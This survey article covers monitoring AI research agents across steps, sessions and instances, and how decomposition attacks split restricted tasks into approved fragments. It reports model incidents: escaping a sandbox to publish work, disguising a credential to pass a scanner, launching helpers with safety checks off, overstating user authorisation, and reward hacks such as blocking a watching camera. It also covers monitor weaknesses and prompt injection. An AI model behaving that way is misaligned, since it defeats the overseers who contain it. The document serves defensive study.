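# Cumulative and cross-instance monitoring of AI research

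## Why approving each step can miss a restricted result

Cumulative monitoring means supervising an AI system according to what its actions add up to. Cross-instance monitoring does the same for many copies of a system working at the same time. Both matter most in research, where a dataset, a program and a design can each be harmless but together give their owner an ability that none of them gives alone. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that most language model services judge only the current request. A research system checked this way can reach a forbidden result through steps that were each approved.

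### Research agents and what they may not produce

An AI research agent is a program built around a large language model that carries out part of the research process and chooses its own next action. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) uses roughly this definition and surveys agents that propose hypotheses, read the literature, write and run experiments, analyse results, and draft and review manuscripts. The newest models do much of this work. Anthropic's November announcement, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), reports that the company's latest model designed three working electronic devices from scratch, solved two open problems in black hole physics and wrote a computer-checked version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours.

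An agent's research trajectory is the whole sequence of questions, experiments, outputs and decisions by which it moves towards a result. Outsiders can rarely inspect one. Of the 24 working systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% came with published code, but only 38% with the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

A trajectory may span many sessions. A session is one continuous run or conversation. When it ends, the agent loses its working context, and the next session starts blank unless someone saved notes or files. An instance is one running copy of a model, and many can work at once. *Claude Code Swarms* (Osmani, 2026) describes how a lead agent in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, can hand parts of a job to several teammate agents, which research, debug and build in parallel.

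A restricted result is knowledge, a design or a capability that a research system may not produce. In practice, the company that runs the model usually decides what is restricted. Familiar examples are help with cyberattacks and with biological or chemical weapons, and some AI development work is now restricted too. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added classifiers (programs that sort text into permitted and forbidden) for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model by training another on its answers, and work that would speed up frontier AI development. Anthropic said it worried about accelerating other developers who would build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards. The AI development classifier targets work such as large-scale training infrastructure and chip design, and Anthropic expected it not to affect most AI research.

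When one of these classifiers flags a request in Anthropic's apps, an older model answers and the user is notified. At launch, users were not notified when the limits on AI development applied. Fortune (2026) reported that for an estimated 0.03% of traffic, the model would still respond but with its effectiveness secretly reduced, and that Anthropic made the limits visible after criticism.

Whether a result is restricted also depends on who requests it. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but vetted organisations can use Mythos with fewer safeguards. A vetted virologist and an anonymous user can therefore send the same request and rightly get different answers.

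### Approval one step at a time

Step-level approval allows or refuses each action on its own, regardless of what the actions add up to. The decision may come from a classifier, a list of forbidden commands or a person. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the common arrangement, which blocks disallowed actions and prompts the user about sensitive ones. The company found this insufficient for models that work for days.

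One advantage of the rule is that it needs no record of what a user did earlier. A check on the request alone can also finish before the model produces its first word, as Sun and colleagues point out, so users notice no delay. The rule is also enough for what *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) calls direct harm, where a single message carries out the harmful purpose and a monitor can recognise it without context.

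Approval of single steps can also shape how an agent learns. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposed a training method of this kind from Google DeepMind, called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. It targets multi-step reward hacks, which are undesired strategies that require at least two steps, none of them enough on its own. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise the reward for its present action plus all the reward that follows, so the agent can learn an early move that raises later reward in a way no human overseer understands. MONA optimises each step only for its immediate reward plus an overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be, and the actual later outcome never affects the training of that step. Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three settings. Under ordinary training, a model that wrote the tests for its own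 code made them trivially easy, a model banned from using nationality in summaries of loan applications hid it in their tone, and an agent in a small grid world blocked the camera that watched it. MONA, with the same supervision, produced none of these behaviours. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) confirmed the contrast for the grid world. An agent trained with MONA will not learn excellent moves that its overseer does not understand, and the method does not prevent hacks that fit inside a single step. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend it for the systems of 2025, for which they preferred more monitoring.

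MONA depends on an overseer being able to judge each step. Farquhar and colleagues advise making steps no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately, and small enough, with a margin of safety, that the agent could not do unacceptable damage within one. This is sound advice for preventing harm within a single step, but making steps smaller does not help when the harm comes from the steps combined.

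### Four approvals and one restricted result

Suppose a restricted result needs four components, A, B, C and D. Each has ordinary uses, and people request each one every day with no interest in the other three. An agent requests A, and a rule that checks each request separately allows it because A alone is not forbidden. The rule allows B, C and D for the same reason, so the agent, or the person behind it, ends up with all four.

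All four decisions were correct by the rule's own standard. The problem is easiest to see in the last one, where a student who needs only D and a collector who already has A, B and C send the same request. A step-level rule has no information that distinguishes them, so it must treat them alike. Sun and colleagues stress that reading the request more carefully does not help, because the request doesn't show what the sender already has.

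Each of the four pieces in the example is a fragment, meaning that it is acceptable alone but contributes to a restricted result. Composition is combining fragments into something that none of them contains. A route is a set of components that together are enough to produce the result. A result may have several routes, so withholding D achieves little if E can replace it.

A rule that cannot tell the collector from anyone else could block a fixed share of all requests for the four components. If it blocks 1% of them at random, the collector still obtains all four with probability 0.99⁴, or about 96%. To cut that chance to one half, the rule would have to refuse about 16% of these requests, nearly all of them from people doing ordinary work. These figures assume that the collector gives up after a single refusal, and a collector who tries again would succeed more often.

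The same tradeoff has arisen in biology. Fable 5's biology classifiers flagged so much harmless work that Anthropic cut its blocks by about 85% in August 2026, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed restricted, and Anthropic conceded that the model was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Withholding a whole field keeps fragments of a restricted result from people who would misuse them, but also from everyone else, which is why vetted access was introduced alongside the classifiers.

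Sun and colleagues assembled 91 tasks that models refuse when asked directly, made up of 365 parts, or about four per task. The tasks in *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) have six parts on average. But both sets contain tasks selected or designed to divide into harmless-looking parts, so they cannot show what share of real restricted work divides this way. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* also gives reason to think that many cases don't divide so cleanly. An agent working through a divided task typically does some smaller, recognisable harm several requests before the one that completes the task, so step-level approval would have a chance of catching it.

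Refusals are much less effective when a restricted question is split into parts that look harmless. For *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) wrote 50 multiple-choice biology questions that well-guarded models refuse and weak models get wrong. GPT-5 answered 1.3% correctly when asked directly, but 45% were answered correctly when a weak model split each question into parts and assembled GPT-5's replies. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 3% to 42%. The score for o3-mini, already 78% when asked directly, rose by only about four points. Splitting the questions therefore made the most difference for models whose refusals had been blocking the most correct answers. Guessing produces some correct answers on a multiple-choice test, and newer models have replaced all of these, but luck is unlikely to explain a gap of about forty points.

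### Who knows the goal

The A-B-C-D pattern can arise in three ways, and they differ in where the goal leaves a trace.

Sometimes a person splits the task on purpose. Brown and colleagues cite a fraud in which people used language models to win remote jobs under false identities. They asked the models for cover letters and answers to interview questions, as any applicant might. No single conversation had to contain the plan, and the provider could recognise the scheme only by reasoning over many sequences of requests.

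An agent can also work around its limits with no malicious person involved. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 records rare cases in which the model got past safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised, and very rare ones in which it launched helper agents with permission checks switched off. These made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and each time the model was trying to finish the user's task. But a rate per completion can understate the risk from an agent that works for a long time. At 0.01%, a run of 1,000 completions would have nearly a one-in-ten chance of containing such a case if the cases were spread evenly, which they probably are not. Much more serious incidents have also occurred. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform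 for sharing AI models. When the plan is the agent's own, its trajectory often reveals the plan through failed attempts, odd detours or written reasoning.

MONA is relevant to this case. An agent trained with MONA gets no training reward for taking step A to reach a payoff at step D that its overseer did not foresee. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the agent may still do so for some other reason, because the method removes an incentive but does not guarantee how the agent will behave. MONA offers no protection against a person who does the planning and hands over A, B, C and D as separate jobs, since an overseer can honestly approve each one.

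Ordinary delegation produces the gap even when nobody is trying to hide anything. A lead agent that gives A to one instance and B to another, like a human manager, has no particular reason to explain the whole project to each helper. This weakens one of the safeguards, the model's own willingness to refuse, because an instance cannot refuse to serve a purpose it hasn't been told about. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* notes that a user or another agent may split a task across different tools and agents, none of which then has the broader context. The lead agent's instructions may state the goal openly, but a monitor that reads only the helpers' sessions will not see it.

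### Recall, false alarms and how far a monitor looks

Any of these monitors can be judged by its recall, the share of real violations it catches, and its false-positive rate, the share of harmless activity it wrongly flags. Suppose a laboratory's agents complete 10,000 research runs in a month and 20 of them produce a restricted result. A monitor that flags 15 of the 20 has a recall of 75%. If it also flags 100 of the 9,980 harmless runs, its false-positive rate is about 1%. Even at that low rate, 100 of the 115 flagged runs that someone has to review are false alarms. If only 2 runs produced a restricted result, the same monitor would still raise about 100 false alarms and catch one or two real cases on average.

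Companies often publish figures that resemble these but measure something else. The 0.03% for Fable 5's limits on AI development is the share of all traffic that Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect, rightly or wrongly. The 85% cut in biology blocks measures the drop in alarms and doesn't show whether any real violations now get through.

A monitor's score also depends on what counts as a detection. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* includes a measure that credits a monitor for flagging any one of the requests in a divided task. A stricter test would credit only flags raised before the last fragment went out, and a monitor that does well on the first measure can do badly on this one.

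A monitor can cover a single run, one actor over time, or many instances together. A session-bound monitor, which keeps no information after a session closes, can follow only a single run, so it would find A, B, C and D if an agent collected them all in that run. If the agent obtained A in March and D in June, the monitor has to follow one actor over time. It must then be stateful, meaning that it keeps information from earlier activity and uses it to judge new activity, and it needs a linking key, such as an account or a payment method, to tell that the two sessions belong together. Brown and colleagues give their defender both a stable identifier and a store of past exchanges. If four instances under four accounts each ask for one component, no single history contains the set, and a monitor has to find it among the requests of everyone else who wanted A, B, C or D for other reasons.

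## Watching one research run from start to finish

The simplest cumulative monitor follows a single run and judges each new action together with everything that came before it. OpenAI built one in 2026, after a model that could work for very long periods got past checks designed for single actions.

### OpenAI's trajectory monitor

The model was an internal general-purpose system that had recently disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim in geometry. OpenAI allowed limited, monitored use of it inside the company. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they hit a restriction. This one often kept trying, sometimes by looking for ways out of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain its actions.

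In one incident, an OpenAI model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was told to post its results only to Slack, the company's chat tool, but it followed the contest's rules, which required entrants to submit on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. It spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then published its method. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other entrants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it.

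In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected a login credential. The model then disguised the credential and wrote, in both its reasoning and its comments to the user, that it was doing this to get past the scanner. Someone checking only the second attempt would have had little reason to flag it, but anyone reading the whole log would have seen the block, the stated plan and the second attempt in order.

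OpenAI paused access to the model because of incidents like these and added a monitor that reads the entire trajectory as it develops. The monitor looks for signs that the model is bypassing a safety boundary or a limit set by the user. When it finds them, it can pause the session and alert the user, who examines the run and can let the model continue if the alarm was false. In March, *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) had described an earlier OpenAI system that reviewed sessions only after they ended. That would have been too late for the contest entry, because the other entrants would already have learned the method.

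To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of the internal tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged every miss to be low-severity. It published no percentages for this test and no false-positive rate. A replay doesn't reproduce the original run exactly, so the model may misbehave differently the second time, or not at all.

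In one action the monitor missed, the model launched a second agent with its safety checks switched off, which the job did not require. In another, it explored other machines belonging to its user and tried unsuccessfully to reach those of other employees. A third would have shut down every process the model had permission to stop, and it did no damage only because the command timed out. The consequences of these actions happened to be small, but the misses give little reason to expect the monitor to catch a similar action with worse consequences.

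OpenAI restored limited access and observed no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. It had also trained the model to remember its instructions better during long runs, so the monitor may not be the only reason. In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) warned that a company that patches one failure after another is sitting on a time bomb. The replay test is open to this criticism because it used failures OpenAI already knew about.

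If such a monitor is used against restricted results, its alerts have to go to someone other than the user. Alerting the user works when the agent has departed from what the user wanted, but a user who is collecting A, B, C and D can tell the model to continue. By October, OpenAI's internal monitoring had several layers. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists probes that read the model's internal activity, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally a human response. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, not counting the time it takes to notice a problem and make that decision.

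### How SciTrace carries risk through a run

OpenAI's July account doesn't explain how its monitor combines evidence from different points in a run. *SciTrace* (Swaminathan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more detailed design for research agents and tests its parts separately.

SciTrace extends SafeScientist, a 2025 system by Zhu, Zhang and colleagues that takes research through four stages. The Thinker generates and discusses ideas, the Experimenter writes code and uses tools, the Writer drafts a paper and the Reviewer assesses it. SafeScientist has four layers of protection, including a monitor on the initial prompt and another on tool calls, but they don't share their findings. If the prompt monitor marks a topic as dual-use (useful for both beneficial and harmful purposes), the Experimenter doesn't receive that label.

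SciTrace carries that warning forward. At each stage, the agent's own language model receives the current task, the earlier risk signals and some safety checks retrieved from memory. The model assigns one of five levels (safe, low risk, warning, high risk or block) and recommends whether to proceed, modify the work, flag it or block it. The prompt changes with the stage. For example, the Thinker's prompt focuses on dual-use potential, and the Writer's on what the paper would disclose.

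The run as a whole also has a level, max(r₁, …, rₙ), where r₁, …, rₙ are the levels of all the signals so far and the maximum is the worst of them. SciTrace raises it one step further when certain categories occur together, such as dual-use research and hazardous synthesis. A warning from the first stage therefore still counts for the rest of the run, even if it was mistaken.

This rule takes the worst signal and does not add signals up. Four low-risk signals for A, B, C and D still give a low overall risk, unless two of them form one of the listed pairs. Apart from those pairs, signals can accumulate only through the language model, which sees the earlier signals when it rates a new one and may rate the new one more severely because of them.

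A separate component checks every tool call before it runs. In one request, a language model judges whether the underlying request is harmful, whether the call and the full call history together form a dangerous sequence, and whether the call is unsafe on its own. SciTrace combines the three judgements into one score and then allows, modifies or blocks the call. If it modifies or blocks the call, a second request to the model produces a safer alternative so the research can continue. In one biology task, SafeScientist's monitor would have approved two database searches and then a prediction. SciTrace stopped the prediction because of the risk it posed in combination with the searches, and redirected the agent to an organism that does not cause disease.

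Swaminathan and colleagues tested SciTrace on SciSafetyBench, a set of 240 high-risk research tasks and 120 tasks involving risky tool use, spread evenly over six scientific fields. With no protection, the four models made safe tool calls about 42% of the time on average. SafeScientist's separate filters raised this to about 79%, and SciTrace raised it another 14.3 points, to 93%. The separate filters accounted for most of the improvement over no protection, but SciTrace removed about two thirds of the unsafe calls that remained.

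For one of the models, Qwen2.5-72B, they also added SciTrace's two components one at a time:

| Configuration | Safe tool calls | Rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| SafeScientist alone | 78.1% | 87.0% |
| With the risk state only | 79.2% | 89.5% |
| With the tool-call check only | 89.7% | 86.8% |
| With both (SciTrace) | 92.5% | 93.0% |

Carrying warnings between stages did little for tool safety by itself. Nearly all of the gain came from the tool-call check. But only one of the check's three questions concerns earlier calls, and this comparison adds all three at once, so it is hard to tell how much of the 11.6-point gain comes from reading the history and how much from better monitoring of single calls.

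A more direct test used 80 tasks in which SafeScientist had approved every tool call but GPT-4o, acting as judge, rated the whole sequence unsafe. SciTrace caught 63 of them, or 78.8%. It did best in biology and medicine, at 83%, and worst in information science, at 64%, where the danger often came from combining data about people or moving it out of a system. The tool-call check was designed mainly around physical synthesis, so a monitor of this kind may need a separate definition of a dangerous sequence for each field.

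The 78.8% is recall measured against GPT-4o's judgments, so any dangerous sequence GPT-4o missed is not among the 80. On an informal sample of 60 tasks, GPT-4o's safety scores correlated with human labels at about 0.81 in biology and chemistry, but only about 0.62 in physics and material science.

Swaminathan and colleagues also credit the accumulated risk state for SciTrace's resistance to an agent that tries to steer a group discussion towards harm. SciTrace rejected 65% of these attempts, against 39% for SafeScientist. They say that signals build up over several turns until the system blocks further concessions. The results only weakly support this explanation. Rejection of gradual persuasion, where accumulation should help most, rose by 26.1 points, but rejection of a role-play attack that needs only one turn rose by 25.8. Something other than accumulation probably accounts for much of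 the gain.

Every task in the benchmark carries some risk, so these results don't measure how often SciTrace would interrupt harmless research. Direct refusals rose by only 5.9 points and research quality ratings rose slightly, so SciTrace didn't score well just by refusing everything. The extra checks lengthened each run by 37% to 44%. All four models (Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o) date from 2024. SciTrace uses the same model for the research and the safety checks, so a newer model would improve both the monitor and the agent it watches, and we can't tell from these experiments which would improve more.

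### Research agents and the model's own refusals

Research agents routinely divide a job among components, which can hide the job's purpose from the component doing the harmful part. A trajectory monitor would be less necessary if the model inside an agent reliably refused harmful work. Two studies from 2026 tested how reliably models still refuse harmful work inside such agents.

*BioVeil MATRIX* (Provatas, Self et al., 2026) tested two research agents, Biomni and K-Dense Analyst, and three ordinary chatbots on ten kinds of misuse-related biology prompts. The chatbots refused in 23 of 30 tests, while the agents refused in none of their 20. Half of the agents' answers reached the top of a four-level harm scale, meaning they laid out something like a workable process.

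Provatas and colleagues suspect that the agents break a forbidden request into steps that each look permissible. They did not test this, and they acknowledge other explanations, such as weaker safety instructions. They used the public web versions of all five systems and could not see their internal workings. The agents and the chatbots may also run on different underlying models, and the choice of model alone can greatly affect how often a system refuses. ChatGPT 5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each refused nine of the ten prompts, but Grok 4.1 refused only five.

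A cleaner comparison keeps the model fixed and changes only the software around it, called the harness. Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, did this with 50 harmful chemistry requests, five scientific harnesses and four GPT models. They made each plain request three times and counted a failure if any of the three answers was harmful. Without a harness, GPT-5.2 failed on 2% of the requests. It failed on 20% inside ChemToolAgent, 24% inside Biomni and 72% inside DrugAgent, but stayed at 2% inside STELLA.

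The newest model in the study, GPT-6-Luna, did better. None of the harnesses raised its failure rate on plain requests. But under an attack that adapts to the model's previous answers, its failure rate rose from 2% without a harness to between 8% and 30% with one, and GPT-5.5's rose from 2% to between 38% and 60%. Some combinations of model and harness lowered the rate. For example, GPT-5.2 failed under the adaptive attack 56% of the time without a harness and 36% with the CACTUS harness.

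These results show that a harness can weaken a model's refusals, but they don't establish that splitting the work is the reason. Lee and colleagues switched off some components for the adaptive attack. With GPT-5.5, Biomni failed on 56% of requests with its tools and 60% without them, and turning off STELLA's memory raised its failure rate from 54% to 56%. Tools and memory are therefore unlikely to be the main causes. The remaining candidates are the harness's instructions, its repeated calls to the model and the way it routes work between those calls, which are difficult to separate because they depend on one another. GPT-5.5 also judged which answers were harmful, and Lee and colleagues call for experts to check whether the chemistry in those answers was correct.

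Whichever cause turns out to be right, a laboratory cannot assume that its research agent will refuse as often as the bare model does. Provatas and colleagues recommend safety checks on intermediate plans, on handovers between tools and on the workflow as a whole. A monitor that reads the full run is well placed to make these checks because it can compare a subtask with the original request, even when the component doing the subtask cannot.

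### Whether more history helps

A monitor should presumably do better when it sees more of the run. Chen, Joshi and colleagues tested this in *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (2025). Their sequential monitor rereads the accumulated requests each time a new one arrives and estimates how likely they are to serve a harmful goal. For their dataset, DecomposedHarm, they turned harmful agent tasks into series of harmless-looking requests, and people checked the results. They found that monitors with the history beat monitors without it, and that inserting unrelated harmless requests made the harmful goal harder to recognise.

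*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* took 582 harmful and 583 harmless series of requests from DecomposedHarm. The harmful series had a median of seven requests each. A language model filled in the agent's replies and the results of its tool calls. The benchmark also included a second version of every harmful conversation, with harmless requests mixed in. Another set of conversations covered prompt injection, in which text from an email or a web page contains instructions that the agent may mistake for its user's.

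The table shows four monitors built on the same small model, Gemma 4. AUC is the probability that a monitor scores a randomly chosen harmful conversation higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance. Recall is measured with each monitor allowed to flag at most 10% of harmless conversations. A flag counts as on time if it comes between the agent's first commitment to anything harmful and the action that completes the overall goal.

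| What the monitor reads | What it rates | AUC, divided tasks | Recall, divided tasks | First flag on time, divided tasks | AUC, prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message | The agent's action | 0.904 | 78% | 33% | 0.921 |
| The whole conversation | The intent of all the tasks together | 0.960 | 96% | 17% | 0.521 |
| The whole conversation | The agent's latest action | 0.952 | 94% | 43% | 0.985 |
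| Quotes picked from the conversation | How suspicious the quotes are | 0.953 | 93% | 50% | 0.990 |

History clearly improved detection on divided tasks, raising recall from 78% to 96%. AUC rose for all nine monitor models on which the researchers made the comparison. Mixing in harmless requests lowered the Gemma monitors' recall by no more than five percentage points. These results support the finding of Chen, Joshi and colleagues, but not independently, because the harmful requests come from their dataset.

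But the same change cut the share of well-timed flags from 33% to 17%, and on prompt injection the monitor did no better than guessing. This happened because the harmless conversations also contain the planted instruction, which the agent ignores, and a monitor that rates the content of the whole conversation reacts to the instruction either way. Telling the monitor to use the history as background and rate only what the agent is doing now recovered most of the lost performance, and lowered AUC on divided tasks by less than 0.01.

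A related problem is that monitors often flag conversations in which the agent refuses. The researchers copied the harmful conversations but had the agent decline at the first harmful step. Monitors that rated overall intent flagged between 82% and 99% of these copies on nine of the ten models tested, often giving the refusal a very high score. Monitors that rated the agent's action did better but still flagged 28% to 48% on most models. A reviewer would therefore receive many cases that the agent had already handled by refusing.

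The poor timing is less worrying than it looks, because nearly all of the badly timed flags came too early. The researchers examined 21 of these early flags. Eighteen fell on preparation for the harmful act, two on steps that were already harmful, and one on nothing of concern. Cumulative monitoring is largely meant to stop a collector during preparation, so most of these flags could reasonably count as successes. Many also came only one message early, on the user's request instead of the agent's response to it. If the intent-rating monitor had scored only the agent's messages, 41% of its flags would have been well timed.

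The timing figures are also somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose each monitor's threshold using the same conversations they tested it on. With the threshold fixed in advance, the Gemma monitor that reads everything and rates the latest action put only 21% of its first flags in the right place, a smaller share than the monitor with no history. With Qwen3.6 as the monitor, the version with history still did slightly better, at 40% compared with 36%. The benchmark therefore doesn't show that more history improves timing in general.

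False alarms are the more serious obstacle. In the laboratory with 9,980 harmless runs a month, a 10% false-positive rate would produce about 1,000 false alarms alongside 20 real violations. For the first three monitors in the table, tested on both kinds of attack, no threshold could keep false positives to 2% and still catch anything in five of the six combinations, because the monitors gave too many harmless conversations the highest possible score.

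The monitor in the last row of the table uses two model calls. One picks out quotes that bear on whether the agent is behaving suspiciously, and the other scores those quotes without seeing the rest of the run. This monitor judged less text than the two that read everything and still had the best timing. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for language models that monitor agents operating a computer directly. Those monitors were right only 77% of the time on average, and summarising the run in layers improved performance by up to 13%. Although they used models that are now well out of date, both results suggest that selecting the relevant parts of a run matters about as much as having access to all of it.

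Selection will matter more as runs get longer. Tian and colleagues limited their agents to 15 steps by default, and one of the benchmark's longer examples has 72 messages. OpenAI built its monitor for models that may work for days or weeks, much longer than the runs in the published experiments. A method that handles 72 messages could easily miss two related actions separated by several thousand others.

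### When the run ends

Even a monitor that missed nothing within a run would lose its record when the run ended. SciTrace keeps one risk level and one list of tool calls for each run, so the next run starts at "safe" with an empty list. The monitors in the benchmark each judge a single conversation, so they also carry no record into the next one.

The agent's work can last longer than that, because the agent can save A to a file that a later session can open. A monitor that starts afresh cannot trace the file's origin without a record that survives between sessions.

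## Recording what an agent has obtained across sessions

A record that outlasts the session has to show what the agent obtained and who now has it. Keeping such a record requires logging the right events and reliably identifying when two sessions belong to the same actor.

### What to log

Prompts alone are a poor record of what anyone obtained, because a model may respond to the same prompt by refusing, answering badly or answering in full. The log therefore also needs the model's outputs. It needs tool results too, because an agent can find information in a database and never repeat it in a reply. It should also include files and stored memory, meaning the notes that some agents keep automatically and load into later sessions.

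*From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) describes TRACE, a system for auditing agents. Before each call to the model, TRACE saves the complete context the model will receive. It also saves every tool call, every file change, and each step in the use of a stored memory, from its selection to any later modification. The agent cannot see the logging software. With these logs, an investigator can check what the agent had in front of it when it acted, instead of guessing from the final output. However, each run uses a fresh temporary workspace, so a laboratory would still have to connect the logs of separate runs.

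*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) would add the agent's reasoning to the log, including how it divided its goal and which plans it rejected. This could help a reviewer tell whether an agent split a task for convenience or to get around a limit. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that public databases of AI incidents depend on voluntary reports, which usually leave out such reasoning because it may be sensitive.

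The log is unreliable if the agent can change it. Most agents keep a simple log file that a malicious tool or add-on can overwrite, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026). The paper recommends append-only storage, where programs can add entries but not alter old ones. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has called for logs that resist tampering by the agents themselves. Such tampering is plausible, given that OpenAI's model disguised a credential to get past a scanner.

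*Authorization Architectures* also lists provenance links, which trace each new result to the earlier results it came from, and describes them as the part of a log that takes the most resources to record and search. They may also be the most useful part for cumulative monitoring, since they would connect a file saved in March to a design finished in June.

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* advises selective logging and restricted access because logs can contain sensitive user data. But a fragment looks harmless when the agent produces it, so nobody can be sure at that point which outputs are safe to leave out of the log.

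Official logging requirements are general. The European Union's AI Act, as *Agentic process evidence* (2026) quotes it, requires high-risk AI systems to allow automatic recording of events over their lifetime. The paper also points out that this rule does not automatically cover a tool used to develop another product, so it might not apply to many research agents.

The research organisation RAND comes closer to cumulative monitoring in *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026), a collection of security measures for developers and policymakers. One entry, *Recording Agent and Model Activity, Tool Invocation, and Prompt Chains*, proposes logging what agents do and analysing the logs for dual-use patterns. It refers readers to NIST guidance and a long list of commercial monitoring products, but it does not define a dual-use pattern or explain how to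 find one that spans several sessions.

### Tying sessions to one actor

Developers who build applications on OpenAI's models can attach a safety identifier to each request. This stable code, typically a scrambled version of the end user's email address, lets OpenAI group one person's requests without learning their identity. OpenAI's *Safety checks* recommends these identifiers but does not require them. They do not carry over between sessions or between OpenAI's different interfaces, so the developer has to send the same value every time. If the developer generates a new value for each session, one user's sessions appear to come from different people.

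Developers have a reason to give OpenAI identifiers for their users. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, an entire organisation can lose access if suspicious activity passes a threshold and the organisation has not supplied identifiers. If it has supplied them, OpenAI may suspend only the user concerned, after warnings and human review. A suspended user could open another account, and OpenAI leaves it to the developer to prevent this.

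A linking key can split one actor's record or merge the records of several. Sun and colleagues distinguish a linkable group, the requests that a service can connect, from an access coalition, the requests whose answers reach the same party. If one person uses two accounts, their requests form one coalition but two linkable groups, so neither record is complete. Now suppose four members of a university laboratory share an account, and each needs a different one of A, B, C and D for an unrelated project. The record shows one actor with all four components. Whether that is a false alarm depends on whether the four people share their results, which the service cannot see.

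Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, suggest keys that are harder to obtain in large numbers than user accounts, such as payment methods, device fingerprints and IP addresses, but they did not test any of them. Some would make the shared-account problem worse. For example, everyone on a campus network may appear under the same IP address.

Agents further complicate the choice of key, since one user may run many of them. OpenAI advises companies to distinguish the responsible user or organisation from the agent, the software it runs in and the task. An inventory of components should be tied to the responsible user, because the user keeps the results after the agent has shut down. When a lead agent delegates, every helper therefore has to pass on the user's identity. *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), a draft from the internet standards body IETF, proposes that each participant write its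 own audit records and pass on the audit context with every interaction. Under the Singapore Consensus, whoever operates the software that coordinates the agents is responsible for keeping these audit trails coherent.

### Four ways to judge the record

A monitor with a good log and a reliable key still needs a rule for how much of the past to consider. The published tests cover four designs, and each can lose a fragment in a different way.

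| Design | What it keeps between sessions | How it can miss a fragment |
|---|---|---|
| Session-bound judge | Nothing | The fragment looks harmless in its own session |
| Full-log reader | Every message, read together | Harmless messages surround the fragment |
| Short list | The most suspicious messages | The fragment does not look suspicious enough |
| Inventory | The listed components obtained so far | The fragment is not on the list, or the monitor fails to recognise it |

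### Magnet's inventory of components

Isak and Dressman first measured the effect of splitting a harmful task across sessions. They gave nine models two objectives, a phishing kit and a simple improvised weapon, each already divided into subtasks. The models received the subtasks in a single prompt, in successive messages of one conversation, or in separate sessions, with 20 runs of every combination. A run succeeded if the combined outputs earned at least half the points on a checklist. The success rate was 18.7% for the single prompt, 26% within one conversation and 37.4% across sessions. Refusals fell in the same order, so models seem to resist misuse partly because they can see the other subtasks. The success rate did not increase meaningfully for Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5.4.

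In these experiments, the user combines the fragments elsewhere, so the defender never sees the finished product. Isak and Dressman contrast this with MOSAIC-Bench, an experiment in which the harm builds up in a shared codebase. A reviewer can inspect the whole product, although language model reviewers still approved about a quarter of the vulnerable changes. A laboratory whose agents save everything to its own storage is closer to MOSAIC-Bench and can check its files as well as its logs.

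Magnet reconstructs what the user has taken. Experts first write a list C of components and specify which of them each harmful result requires. After session j, a language model reads the assistant's outputs and fills in a vector vⱼ with one entry for every component on the list: 1 if the session produced it and 0 if it did not. The actor's inventory after n sessions is

V = v₁ ∨ v₂ ∨ … ∨ vₙ,

where ∨ is the logical OR, which gives 1 if either entry is 1. For each listed route, Magnet works out what share of the required components have a 1 in V. It flags the actor when that share reaches a chosen threshold.

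Take a list with only our four components, all of them required, and an actor with five sessions:

| Session | What it produced | Vector | Inventory afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1000 | 1000 |
| 2 | Nothing on the list | 0000 | 1000 |
| 3 | B | 0100 | 1100 |
| 4 | A again | 1000 | 1100 |
| 5 | C | 0010 | 1110 |

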